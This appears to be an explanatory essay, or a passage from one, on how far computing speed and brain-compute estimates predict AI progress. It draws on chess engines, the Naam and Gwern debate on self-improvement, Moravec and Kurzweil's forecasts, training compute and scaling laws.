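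Deep Blue also needed a good method. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line of play could look only about seven half-moves (moves by one player) ahead with 36 billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips lines that can't affect the choice of move. At its best, it reduces the effective number of choices per position from 35 to about six, the square root of 35, so the same 36 billion positions reach between 13 and 14 half-moves ahead. Without pruning, the machine would have had to be tens of billions of times faster to look that far ahead.

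DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million (Silver et al., 2018). In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It used a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, so it could skip most of the alternatives.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, but it probably did more arithmetic per second. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, each able to do about 92 trillion simple operations per second, which allows up to six billion operations per position. Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores and had time for only about 2,000 clock ticks per position. Anyone comparing the two programs by speed would have had to know whether to count positions or operations, and they could only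 have learned that from the games.

### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Extra speed helps some problems much more than others. If the cost of a problem doubles with each added element, as when a program tries every combination of switches that can be on or off, a machine that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time:

*2²⁰ = 1,048,576*

If each element added to a problem multiplies the number of operations needed by *b*, a machine that is *S* times faster can handle log *S* ÷ log *b* more elements in the same time. A millionfold speed-up extends a chess search with six effective choices per move by about eight half-moves, or four moves by each player.

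| How the cost grows with the size of the problem | Gain from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 1,000,000 times larger |
| With the square of size | 1,000 times larger |
| With the cube of size | 100 times larger |
| Doubles with each element | 20 more elements |
| Grows sixfold with each half-move | 8 more half-moves |

Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning against the idea that AI could quickly make itself far more intelligent. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That new mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

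In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies to Naam that an AI could always match its own level by copying itself, so it would not have to settle for 70%. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing, but a capable system may be able to get more. The computation required usually grows fastest for exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a problem that quickly becomes intractable. Yet mathematicians have solved one case with 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

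Gwern mainly replies that a small gain can decide a contest. He compares Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating, 2882, with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Under the rating formula, Komodo is expected to score 94% of the points in a single game and has about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. The match figure assumes no draws, but strong players draw often, so the real chance could be different.

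His example shows how eight extra half-moves could matter. If each were worth 60 rating points, it would give a player only about 58.5% of the points against an otherwise equal opponent. Eight of them together would add 480 points, slightly more than the gap between Carlsen and Komodo. (The value of 60 points is an assumption, and in practice extra depth tends to be worth less the deeper a program already looks.)

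This reply works best where there is an opponent, because a trading firm or a chess player only has to be better than the competition. A chemist who needs to simulate a molecule with 50 more electrons isn't helped by being ahead of other chemists. For problems like that, raw speed provides only the gains in the table, unless someone finds a better method.

Gwern also compares the numbers of neurons in animals. A cat has about 760 million, 11 times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. People have 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat, and have remade much of the planet. He takes this as evidence that diminishing returns can still lead to enormous consequences. But elephants have 267 billion neurons, which he explains by the size of their bodies. A rating based on neurons that put an elephant's brain at three times a human's would not be measuring intelligence.

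### A dog's mind at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He expected that it would not, unless someone also rewired it. He called a human mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity" and thought that qualitatively better minds would matter more.

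The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposing view for human minds, but not for those of dogs. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that human minds can in principle understand anything that can be understood, so any further differences between minds come down to speed and memory. Similarly, a very simple computer can run any program that a powerful one can, given enough time and storage.

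If Deutsch is right, extra speed is largely wasted on minds below a certain threshold, while minds above it are limited only by speed and memory. Vinge's thought experiment about a dog is then no objection, because dogs are below the threshold. The disagreement is over whether minds above the human level differ from ours in anything except speed and memory, which can't be settled by considering dogs.

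Gwern doubts that the computing argument matters much in practice. An ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks could perhaps work out human civilisation, he writes, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. Somebody would also have had to set the ant up to use the notebooks well. People are in a better position because they can write the notebooks themselves. Even so, humans had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone did algebra, which suggests that they lacked more than thinking time.

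Evidence from existing AI is mixed. A fast system can make up for poor judgement if it can recognise a good answer. Deep Blue did this by counting pieces and scoring positions at the end of each line of play. But more speed would not have helped with the tasks that METR's GPT-5 agent failed every time. Nor would speed help a dog find a proof, because the dog could not recognise one even if it came across it by accident.

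### When the hardware arrived

Moravec and Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's computing speed to predict when machines would match people. In 1998 Moravec put the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second and expected affordable computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. He thought AI had advanced slowly because researchers had worked for decades with machines about as powerful as an insect's nervous system. In 1999 Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted that a supercomputer would reach that speed by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer by about 2020. He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing people in conversation that it was human.

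Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec thought hardware alone would be enough. Carlsmith notes that both recognised the difficulty of creating the software. Kurzweil gave software a chapter of his 2005 book, and Moravec argued that computing power determined the pace of progress.

The table shows when a supercomputer first reached each level on the standard test for ranking supercomputers, along with something AI could do at about that time.

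| Operations per second | Brain estimate | Supercomputer | AI at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | A driverless car finished a 132-mile desert course |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" | Roadrunner, 2008 | A Go program beat a professional with a nine-stone head start |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | Tianhe-2, 2013 | Neural networks sorted photographs into 1,000 categories |
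| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's main range | Summit, 2018 | Language models answered questions about a short passage |
| 10¹⁸ | Above Carlsmith's main range | Frontier, 2022 | ChatGPT wrote essays and simple programs |

Kurzweil's date for supercomputers was only about three years early, but the machines of 2013 were nowhere near general human ability. His forecast for cheap hardware did worse. A $1,600 graphics card from 2022, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, does about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second and a few times more at low precision. Per $1,000, that falls short of his target by a factor of 100 or more. The same card roughly matches Moravec's forecast.

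Their dates for AI itself have held up better than this might suggest. Language models became widely useful in the early 2020s, around when Moravec expected the hardware. Jones and Bergen (2025) found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it had instructions to play a persona. A five-minute conversation is a much easier test than the hours of questioning Kurzweil had in mind, and a model can pass for a person without doing a person's work as well. Still, forecasters who ignored hardware and expected no such models for a century did worse.

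Estimates of 10¹⁴ and 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain differ 200-fold, but when hardware price-performance doubles every year or two, that difference shifts a forecast by only about eight to fifteen years. A forecast can therefore get the date roughly right even with a poor estimate of the brain, which makes it hard to say how much credit the estimate deserves.

### Running a model and training it

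Estimates of the brain's operations per second describe the computing needed to run a mind that already exists. Developers of neural networks also have to train them, and the computation this requires is measured in total operations (FLOP), not operations per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. He describes training as turning computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write.

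This helps explain why the hardware of 2005 didn't bring the AI of the 2020s. Blue Gene/L did about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second that year. GPT-3 needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train:

*1.4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 3.5 × 10¹¹ = 400 tokens per second*

*3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ = 2.2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 70 years*

In 2005, the machine could in principle have run GPT-3 faster than anyone can read, if someone had supplied the trained weights. Producing those weights on the same machine would have taken until the 2070s. Both estimates assume perfect use of the machine, so the real speeds would have been lower. The machine already performed enough operations per second to run GPT-3, but no comparable program existed.

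AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself before its match against Stockfish. What it learned from those games let it examine relatively few positions during the match, but a count of its operations during the match does not include that training.

Operation counts don't measure learning any better than they measure thinking. Some forecasters compare training runs with the learning a person does over a lifetime. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years (about a billion seconds). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, twenty times as much, yet GPT-4 was still worse than an adult at many things. The lifetime total also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain.

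### What computing power does predict

Computing power still matters. Within one family of models, training compute predicts performance well. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly, by about 11% for each tenfold increase in training computation, if developers also enlarge the model and its training data suitably. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

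The prediction is about error on text, and it is less clear which abilities a given reduction in error will bring. It also holds only while training methods stay similar. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model trained two years later needs an eighth of the FLOP to do as well. Training compute is therefore useful for comparing models of the same kind and period.

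Brain-compute estimates also have a narrower use than popular comparisons suggest. Carlsmith offers his only as evidence that hardware is sufficient, and even a computer that is fast enough can run short of memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a model the size of a human brain, he couldn't store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program regenerated the model's anatomy at every time step.

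If matching a brain took 10²⁵ operations per second, as some detailed simulations would, hardware would keep human-level AI out of reach for a long time, however good the software became. Carlsmith concludes that it very probably takes less than 10²¹, which makes this obstacle unlikely. But his conclusion gives no reason to expect that a computer with 10¹⁵ operations per second will be intelligent.

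Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work in a 2020 forecast that tried to deal with the training problem. She combined estimates of the brain's computing with several assumptions about how much training a machine would need. These ranged from the computation in a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP, to all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Her median date for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, partly because of what existing models could already do. Because the extremes were 17 orders of magnitude apart, the date depended heavily on judgements that couldn't be derived from the brain estimates.

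More recent forecasters need the brain less as a reference point because they can measure AI systems directly. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a new forecasting model based mainly on the trend in METR's time horizons. The group considers extrapolation from the brain's computing power one of several possible methods. Computing power is still an important input, since it limits how many experiments AI companies can run and how large a model they can train. But the forecast depends on what tasks the resulting systems complete, so an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power matters much less than it did for Moravec and Kurzweil. The weaknesses of time horizons matter more, including the shortage of very long tasks and the differences between METR's tests and ordinary work.
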